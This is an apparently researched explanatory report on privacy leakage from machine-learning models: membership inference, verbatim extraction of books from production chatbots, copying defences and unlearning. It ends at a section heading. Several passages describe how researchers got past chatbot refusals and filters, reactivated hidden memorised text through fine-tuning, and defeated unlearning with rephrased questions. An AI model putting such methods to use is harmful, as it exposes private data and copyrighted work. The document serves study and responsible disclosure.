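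When a model had trained on a patient's earlier data, its predictions moved towards the patient's earlier state of health. Suppose a model trained on three normal electrocardiograms from a woman who later has a heart attack. Her new recording still resembles her old ones in ways unrelated to the heart attack, so the model may give the heart attack too low a probability. In simulated use, models that had trained on a patient's earlier data were significantly less likely to detect a new condition. When the patient's health had not changed, they were more accurate than they would otherwise have been. A clinical trial that does not separate these two situations could easily miss the harm, because most returning patients' health has not changed.

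The number of missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest. Knolle and colleagues had chosen the split dates to include more new conditions than usual, and measured the loss of sensitivity only on records where they had already detected an effect. The results therefore show the direction of the error but not how often it would occur in a clinic, where a doctor would normally also check the model's answer.

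Diagnosis models are often used on populations that include patients whose data trained them. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the same population it now screens. Hospitals usually can't keep the model away from those patients, because they remove names from training data to protect privacy and so can't tell who the patients are. A list of them would reveal the information that membership inference tries to obtain.

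Differential privacy helped here too, but the choice of privacy unit mattered even more. When the unit was a record, predictions still changed significantly for a substantial share of later electrocardiograms at ε = 1. When the unit was a patient, at most two later records were affected at any setting, even at ε = 1,000, where the guarantee offers almost no protection. However, for patient-level privacy, Knolle and colleagues kept only each person's most recent training record, which cut one dataset from 475,512 electrocardiograms to 146,332. At ε = 1,000 the models still memorised about half of the remaining records, but this hardly affected predictions on the same patients' later records. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing repeated records of the same person rather than from the privacy guarantee.

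## OLMo 2: can anyone tell whether a language model was trained on a document?

A novelist may suspect that a chatbot company trained on her book, and a researcher may suspect that a model was trained on the questions used to test it. Both want a membership test, which is harder to do on language models than on diagnosis models because developers often train on each document only once, among billions or trillions of words, and many never disclose their training data.

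A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most membership tests use the probabilities that the model gave to the document's actual tokens. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. The zlib ratio divides the document's total log-probability by its size after compression with the common program zlib, to adjust for repetitive text that any model would predict well. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, say the bottom 20%, because a document from the training data should contain fewer tokens with very low probability.

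### Tests that needed no model

Several papers reported that scores like these worked well, with AUCs of around 0.8. To measure this, researchers needed documents known to be in or out of the training data. They often couldn't see that data, so many sorted documents by date. For instance, the WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members, for any model trained between those dates.

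In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" attacks, which don't use the model. On WikiMIA, they classified a page as a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. This identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that used only which words a page contained identified 94.7%.

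Das and colleagues found the same flaw in all eight benchmarks they examined. One used scientific papers from before March 2023 as members and papers from that month as non-members. On a rebuilt version, they guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. Using only February papers as members and March papers as non-members didn't fully remove the problem. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers at a conference whose submission deadline fell that month.

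If an attack can query the model and still does worse than a word count, its score is not evidence that the model leaks anything. The attack may only be picking up differences in date and topic. The result isn't evidence that models are safe either, because a benchmark with this flaw can't measure leakage.

Attacks score much lower on fairer benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and tests versions saved near the end of the first pass through that data. Documents used before that point are members, and documents scheduled for later in the pass are non-members. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

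Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes the training data for every stage. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and text quality, and removed non-members that shared much wording with the training data. A blind word-count classifier then scored 0.50, no better than chance, as it should. The best attack reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the zlib ratio, one of the simplest, did as well as any. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and levelled off at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of non-members can matter more than the choice of attack.

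### Strong attacks on purpose-built models

None of this shows whether language models leak little or the attacks are weak. The attacks that work best on image classifiers, such as LiRA, need many reference models, and training even one large language model is expensive. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random halves of collections of web text. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack.

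In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

| Weights in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal scores across model sizes because they increased the training data in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for the uneven results. When they kept the amount of data fixed, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack.

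They got higher scores by departing from normal training practice. The attack had an AUC of 0.620 on a 44-million-weight model trained once on its data. Training twice on half as much data raised this to 0.744. After a 140-million-weight model had trained 13 times on the same set of about 500,000 passages, the attack was almost perfect.

The attack's predictions for individual passages were unreliable even when its AUC was fairly good. When Hayes and colleagues retrained models on the same data in a different random order, the predictions for many passages were no more consistent than a coin flip. Detection was also a poor guide to whether the model could reproduce a passage. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest scores in one model, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

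These models were trained on 20 tokens per weight, far fewer than current models. OLMo 2's smallest model, which has about a billion weights, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or thousands per weight. Training 128 copies of it would be too expensive for anyone.

### A twin for OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and three colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm found a way to get a single, nearly ideal reference model (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). OLMo 2 1B was trained in two stages, first on 4 trillion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material, a stage known as mid-training. AI2 released the model as it stood between the two stages, along with the data for the second and the random seed that fixed its order. Banaei's team re-ran the whole second stage in the official order, but swapped in their own documents at chosen points,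 making up 0.135% of the tokens. AI2's final model was trained on the same data everywhere else, so it served as the reference for how the model would have turned out without the insertions.

The documents were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Banaei and colleagues sorted them into 7,814 pairs, matching documents that came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model beforehand. They then randomly chose one document from each pair for training and left the other out. Members and non-members therefore differed only by chance, unlike in the date-based benchmarks.

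The main results use 4,832 document pairs in which one document was inserted once and neither had appeared in the earlier training data. The researchers checked for earlier appearances by searching 8.3 tebibytes of that data for any shared run of 40 or more words. The search could have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps.

For each document d, they computed the gain

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

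where L is the average log-probability per token. They then subtracted the gain of the held-out partner from that of the inserted document. The average difference was 0.0221, which means that reading a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If insertion had no effect, an average this large would be 40 standard deviations from what the coin flips could produce.

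The partners were essential because arXiv papers that neither model was trained on still gained 0.0421, almost twice the 0.0232 that arXiv papers gained from being inserted themselves. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model probably got better at arXiv papers in general. Small differences in how the two teams ran the training may also have contributed. Someone who saw only that the model's probabilities rose on a paper could easily conclude that it had been trained on that paper, when it had only been trained on similar ones.

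### Why one document is rarely enough

An attacker can use the gain as a membership score. With only one reference model, the offline version of LiRA ranks documents in the same order as this score does. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. But with one threshold for all kinds of document, the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.19% at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

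Detection is poor despite the clear average effect because the inserted text helped with some held-out documents much more than others. Their gains averaged 0.0243, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Being in the training data added about 0.022, less than one standard deviation. A high gain may therefore come from a document the model was trained on or from one that merely resembles its training data.

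If one candidate in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at the 1% rate are false alarms. If half the candidates are members, 21% of the flagged documents are false alarms.

Dividing each gain by an estimate of its random error raised the attack's detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source instead raised it to 16.5%, though this requires comparable non-members from each source. Doing both raised it to 31.4%. With separate thresholds alone, the attack detected 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts but 5.5% of arXiv papers. Non-member arXiv papers had such large gains that they had pushed the common threshold too high for the other sources. The rates for individual sources are less precise than the pooled ones because each threshold depends on a handful of non-members.

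Using more of a document helps only up to a point. For long arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but adding the rest of the paper made almost no difference. By then, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between papers, which reading more of one paper can't average out.

No real attacker has the exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried references that an attacker might have. One was AI2's rerun of the second stage with the data in a different order, which stands in for a model that an attacker retrains from the published recipe. Another was the model from before the second stage, which an attacker can download.

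| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained, different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Released model from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None, using Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% | Not reported |

The retrained reference did nearly as well as the twin, but it used AI2's exact data mixture, which an outsider may not be able to rebuild. Without any reference, the loss scored 0.519 and the zlib ratio 0.517. The zlib ratio averaged 0.63 on the same size of model in OLMo-Detect, which did not match members and non-members on predictability. The two studies also used different documents, so predictability may not explain the whole difference, but the loss and the zlib ratio seem to measure mainly how predictable a text is.

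### Why thirteen pairs are enough

Averaging over pairs works because it partly cancels the random differences between documents but preserves the effect of training. The difference in gain within a pair had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, so for one pair the effect is only 0.71 standard deviations. The average over n pairs has the same mean, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √n. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, so the effect is more than 2.5 standard deviations.

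Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a developer who did not use the collection, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one who did (80% power). The average must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero to count as a detection, and the effect must exceed that bar by another 0.842 to clear it 80% of the time. So the number of pairs is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

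which rounds up to 13. When the researchers drew 13 of their real pairs at random, again and again, the test succeeded in 81% of draws. Comparing the average score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members gave an AUC of 0.990, up from 0.767 for single documents.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the documents share. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which had been used to train the model. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and a larger collection would only have made that result look more certain.

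### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Some arXiv papers appeared in the training data more than once. The effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These percentages are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold, but the trend is clear enough. It fits the finding by Hayes and colleagues that repeated passes over the training data make a model easier to attack.

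Much of the documents' effect on the model also faded by the end of the stage. Documents from early in the stage had a peak effect of 0.0843 and kept at most 21% of it by the end. Documents from near the end peaked at 0.0217 and kept up to 82%. The early documents had a larger peak effect because training steps start large and shrink to zero. Their higher peak and greater fading nearly cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the finished model would have found early and late documents about equally detectable, and might have concluded that nothing had faded.

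Before releasing a model, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which is called post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both the treated model and the twin through AI2's official post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. Individual documents became harder to identify because the differences between documents grew relative to the effect, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. By the formula above, a collection test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13.

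All these figures come from one small model and one training stage, with the documents inserted together. Each inserted document also began at the start of a block of training text, which may have made it easier to detect than a document in the middle of a block. But better attacks may exist. Combining the gain with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816, and the researchers did not try any attacks that used the model's gradients. They chose the basic gain score in advance, but most of the other analyses, including the collection test, came later and are exploratory.

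### What a writer, a publisher and a developer can learn

Someone checking a single document will usually get no useful answer. She probably has no close reference model, and without one the scores barely beat guessing. A negative result would not show that the developer left the document out, since the test misses nearly all documents that were in the training data. Her chances are better if the text is short and formulaic or appeared many times in the training data, but she would still need comparable texts that the developer didn't use.

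She also needs token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only generated text. The tester gives the model the opening of a document, collects many continuations, and measures how much of the real text they reproduce. The test reached an AUC of 0.64 against a version of GPT-3.5, but this was on WikiMIA, where dates alone reveal which documents are members. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and explain that few other benchmarks exist for models with secret training data. There is therefore little sound evidence about how well anyone can test a closed model.

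A publisher with thousands of articles is in a much stronger position, as even the weakest reference in the KTH study needed only 87 pairs. Finding non-members is the hard part. Comparing last year's articles with this year's would repeat WikiMIA's mistake, and rejected drafts may differ in quality from published work. A publisher could imitate the coin flip by preparing articles in similar pairs and keeping one from each pair offline, chosen at random, but this would only help with models trained later. The publisher would still need token probabilities and a model close to the one under test, and for a closed commercial model it may have neither.

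Unlike the others, the developer has the training data and the intermediate versions of the model, and can train a twin of the model. It can also decide by coin flip which documents to insert into the training data, then measure the leak directly. A developer that ran only the loss test on OLMo 2 would have seen an AUC of 0.519 and might have concluded that training on a document once leaves no trace.

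The most urgent models to audit may be those a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller collection such as its own emails or medical notes. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, and anyone who can download the original model has a good reference to compare against. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look at where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong and check whether fine-tuning still made the correct token more likely. With GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for three passes, they identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

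The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. On news articles, it identified 82.6% of members when fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. For Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, LoRA cut the rate from 99.0% to 17.6%, so a company that fine-tunes a larger model this way still needs to test it.

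## Production chatbots: recovering training text word for word

Training data extraction recovers the text a model trained on, while a membership test only estimates whether a document was in the training data. Extracting a long enough passage also shows that the model trained on that text, because it could hardly produce several hundred words of a particular novel by luck. Recent studies mostly use famous books, which are easy to check and central to many lawsuits, but the same weakness can expose private messages and phone numbers.

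Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). The passages included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs and computer code, and each came from a single document in the training data. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Post-training teaches chatbots to answer questions instead, so they rarely copy out training text in normal use.

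Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT still contained text from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from the version that ran on GPT-3.5. They told OpenAI 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI later made ChatGPT refuse the requests they had used. Training text could still be extracted through fine-tuning, however. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's own public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, as Cooper recounts in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026).

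### The 50-token test

The standard test takes 100 tokens of text from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and Cooper describes this as the shortest match that researchers accept as evidence of memorisation. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a 20% chance, which is generous for a novel, its chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁵.

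In the usual version of the test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails. Chatbots normally draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, and the answer changes from one try to the next. A probabilistic version of the test therefore measures how likely the model is to produce the passage. With $p_i$ for the probability of the i-th token, given everything before it, the probability of the whole passage is

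$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

and the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 91.2%, the chance p of producing the whole passage in one try is 0.912⁵⁰, or about 1%. The chance of never seeing it in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it appears at least once with probability 63%. The passage appears once per 100 tries on average, but some batches of 100 contain it several times and others not at all. An attacker would need about 230 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. The passages that would have taken Hayes and colleagues about 230,000 tries to extract had a p of about one in 100,000.

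The two versions of the test can give different results. The passage with 91.2% per token passes the usual test because each of its tokens is the most probable one, although a user would see it in only one try out of a hundred. If a passage has 49 nearly certain tokens and one with a probability of 45%, where another token has 50%, it fails the usual test, which always picks the most probable token. A user who draws at random would still get that passage almost half the time.

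Exact matching also misses copies with a changed comma or a missing word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts all continuations within a few edits of the original. For one passage, the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy within five edits was at least 86%. Looser matching makes coincidental matches more likely. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a safeguard that measures the same probability on text the model did not train on and uses the results to set a threshold. A passage counts as memorised only if its probability is above that threshold.

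A novelist who wants to know how much of their book a model has memorised learns little from averages over random samples of training data. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on models whose weights anyone can download. The share memorised varied greatly with the book, the model family and the model's size. In extreme cases, a model had memorised the whole book, and the researchers could get the model to generate it almost word for word.

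### One novel, four chatbots

The models discussed above were not chatbots and had no safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four production models, which companies run as a service: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers had black-box access without token probabilities, so they could not compute p and had only the generated text to judge. They bypassed the safeguards that blocked extraction. They supplied a sentence or two from a book's opening, and all other book text came from the models.

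Even a very good copy of tens of thousands of words has gaps, so Ahmed and colleagues devised a score called near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that match the book in the same order and joins runs separated by at most two words. It discards anything shorter than 20 words, joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and then discards anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

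For example, if a model copies 60 words, changes one, and copies another 55, the program joins the two runs and counts 115 words. If the model copies 60 words and then writes its own text, the program counts none of them, although 60 words would easily pass the 50-token test. Passages that the model produces out of order may not count either, so the score tends to understate how much text the model reproduced.

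For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tested thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and near-verbatim recall was 10% or lower in most experiments. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced more than 94% of four books, including Orwell's *1984*. The researchers recovered nothing from one book with any model. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text, since the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

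As a check, Ahmed and colleagues ran the procedure on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the four models' training data ended. The procedure failed at the first step on every model, as it should if the other results came from memorisation. The length rule matters in cases like GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones*. The model wrote a scene with the right characters and events, but it scored zero because no stretch of it matched the book for long enough.

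The table can't be used to rank the four companies, because each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models and were tuned to recover as much text as possible. The researchers also chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, so the results can't be extended to an average book. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially hard to interpret because it partly reflects refusals rather than what the weights contain. The model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text when they started again from each chapter.

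Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing the results. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

All four models now have newer successors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the successors, so there is little public evidence about how much training text could be recovered from today's chatbots.

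### Fewer copies, less memorisation

A developer can try to keep training text out of a model's weights, remove it afterwards, or leave it there and stop the model from outputting it. Researchers can test whether text was removed or only hidden by changing the model, or how they question it, without supplying the text. If the model then produces the text, it was still in the weights.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in the same year that a model generated a sequence that appeared ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

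A few copies of a text can make a passage from it much more probable because small gains per token compound. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one copy of a paper raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0232, and eight copies raised it by 0.1593. Over 50 tokens, these gains add up to 1.16 and 7.97, making the passage about 3 times (e^1.16) as probable with one copy and about 2,900 times (e^7.97) as probable with eight.

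Deduplication works less well for a famous book, because pieces of it turn up in reviews, fan sites and study guides. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it they could extract. They also searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation. Deduplication that removes only identical strings would therefore miss many copies. The collections were not the tested models' own training data, but any large web crawl probably has the same problem.

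Deduplication also leaves one copy in place, so it makes memorisation rarer but does not rule it out. GPT-2, for example, memorised passages that appeared in only one document. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one copy, but it reduces accuracy.

### Refusals and filters

Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for long stretches of copyrighted text, and some also run a filter that blocks output matching protected works. These measures reduce copying. When Liu and colleagues asked an unmodified GPT-4o for passages from 81 copyrighted books, it never copied more than 26 words in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter returned empty answers that named the book, which lowered some of the model's extraction scores.

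A filter can only recognise works on its list. A company can list novels, but it could hardly list all the private emails that a web crawl picked up. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues had also warned that blocking exact copies still lets through copies with small changes. A filter protects only the company's own service, so it does nothing once the weights are public.

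In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three defences under the same conditions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on five public-domain novels for 20 passes, until it had memorised much of them. They then gave it 200 openings from the novels and measured how much of the next 200 tokens it copied.

One defence changes how the main model chooses each token. A smaller model, trained to over-predict text from the novels, scores every candidate token, and the defence subtracts a multiple of those scores from the main model's. Another defence, preference training, uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour a refusal over a copied passage. The last defence is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model writes anything and substitutes a refusal if copying looks likely.

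| Defence | Average share copied | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | |
| Altered choice of tokens | 19.2–20.3% | Almost no garbled answers |
| Preference training | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions became repetitive loops |
| Classifier | 2.9% | Blocked 84% of requests to describe an event in the books |

Altering the choice of tokens reduced copying only to a certain level, and a stronger setting did not reduce it further. Preference training nearly eliminated copying, but the chatbot then answered questions such as "Who is Jonathan Harker?" in repetitive loops, which left it of little use. The loops affected only 10% to 14% of answers on a second model, Mistral-7B, so the damage depends on the model. The test openings were of the same kind as those used to build the defences, so the figures are a poor guide to how the defences would fare against someone looking for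 a way around them.

None of the three removed memorized text from the main model. The smaller model and the classifier are separate from it, so anyone who has its weights can run it without them. Even the preference training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Meta released versions of Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger open model, from before and after post-training, so researchers can directly check the effect of ordinary post-training. Liu and colleagues measured each version's coverage of several books, meaning the share of a book's words that appear in at least one matching run. The earlier version reached 92.0%, with single passages of up to 2,680 words. Post-training cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%. They then fine-tuned the post-trained version on novels by Haruki Murakami, and coverage of the other authors' books rose to between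 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had evidently hidden much of the text.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The fine-tuning task was to expand a summary into a full passage, a plausible job for a writing assistant. Models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels reproduced passages, some more than 460 words long, by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well in a test on one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered much less text. The researchers think the difference arises because training again on text a model has already seen reactivates what it stored. The models' original training data almost certainly included Woolf's widely digitised novels but not the machine-written stories.

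Their headline figure, that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is much less well supported. The coverage score counts any matching run of five or more words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. Cooper, who also worked on the study of four production models, argues that five words are far too few. A particular run of five words, or about seven tokens, has a probability of about 1 in 80,000 under the same rough assumption of a 20% chance per token. That is tiny for one attempt, but a book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 generated passages of several hundred words each, and the program compares every passage with the entire book.

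Cooper also points out that the summaries could reveal the book's wording. A good writer given a summary that contains "Frodo", "Sam" and "to the marsh", in that order, may produce the book's sentence without any memory of the book. Liu and colleagues removed matches that repeated five or more consecutive words of the summary, but not sentences rebuilt from scattered words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20% to 51% even though no attempt copied more than 20 words in a row from the passage in question.

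A version of the paper that appears to postdate this critique checks for chance matches. Liu and colleagues scored each book against text generated for unrelated books and found average coverage of 11%. Text generated for the book itself averaged 35% coverage when the models were fine-tuned on the same author and 49% when they were fine-tuned on another. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the results, but the check can't rule out help from the summaries, because the ones it used described the unrelated books. Cooper asks for the whole procedure to be run on books published after the models' training ended.

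The same version also sorts the matches by length, which better shows how much text the fine-tuning recovered. In the tests on unrelated authors, 77% of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 49%, so these longer runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. They covered far more of a few books, including 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o.

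Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of hidden text in production models. The dispute is about the amount of text and the cost, which Cooper puts at more than $11,000 for the GPT-4o experiments alone. A reader could not use the output as a cheap substitute for buying the book, since the fragments come out of order and the summaries require a copy of the book. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model still has to test the fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning may remove the refusals it built into the original.

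### Unlearning

Retraining a model from scratch without a document removes the document's influence if no other copies remain in the training data, but this is too expensive to do for every deletion request. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the document.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, August 2026) tested whether unlearning withstands an attacker. Microsoft Research published its own account on 30 November. The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so the model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on all 200 authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two.

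Several unlearning methods did well on the usual measure, Forget Quality, scoring above 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Forget Quality compares the model's behaviour on the deleted questions with that of a model that never trained on those authors, but it uses only plainly worded questions. Gupta and colleagues had another language model rework the questions in eight styles and try again when an attempt failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer came out. Depending on the method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning. Asking the plain questions in seven other languages recovered almost nothing (2.95%), so rephrasing alone is not always enough.

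In these percentages, a success is any attempt that the judge gave a leakage score above 0.2, so partial answers count. A manual check agreed with the automatic verdict in only seven of ten cases. The comparison model still had the information, but a model that never had it might also sometimes score above 0.2 by guessing. The attacks used 40 questions about two authors on one small model that had learned about them through fine-tuning, and they tested recall of facts, not long passages of text. Even so, the small gap between 84.3% and 87.5% is strong evidence that a high Forget Quality score does not guarantee much.

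Other work finds traces of the deleted information inside unlearned models. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model answered questions about people's postcodes with nonsense and scored 100% on forgetting. The study still recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. Inc. Russia reports on an Anthropic study of 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove cybersecurity knowledge. On most questions they could answer before unlearning, 14 of the models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

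An attack can also be too strong to show whether a model has kept deleted information. Some auditors replace the words of a question with lists of numbers, called soft tokens, and use the model's gradients to tune them until the deleted answer appears. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such attacks can make a model produce text it never trained on, because the tuned numbers supply the answer. A fair audit therefore runs the same attack on a model that never had the information and counts only the difference between the results.

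The unlearning methods in these studies are heuristic defences, and tests of them are about as mature as tests of image defences were in 2017. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against adaptive attackers with white-box access.

### Does hidden text count as a copy?

Whether it is enough to hide memorised text rather than remove it depends partly on the law. Someone whose phone number is in the weights has reason to want it removed, since any later change to the model or its safeguards could expose it. For copyright, the courts have not settled whether the weights are a copy. A German court found in a case against OpenAI that memorised text in a model can infringe copyright, and the company has appealed. The High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator did not store the pictures it had trained on.

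More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending in the United States. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though not at the time of writing. On their reading, a refusal or a filter could affect whether a copy exists, even though the weights stay the same. They consider this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. The test would also be awkward to apply, because the same book may be hard to extract from a company's chatbot but easy once a customer has fine-tuned it.

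## Embeddings, token probabilities and training updates: what else a system gives away

Refusals and filters control what a chatbot writes, but a system built around a language model also produces numbers that most users never see. A search index stores embeddings of documents, a programming interface may return the probability of each token, and devices that train a model together exchange updates to its weights. All three can leak private text, and token probabilities can also reveal part of the model. Engineers have often treated these numbers as safe to share because people can't read them directly.

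### Guess, re-embed, correct

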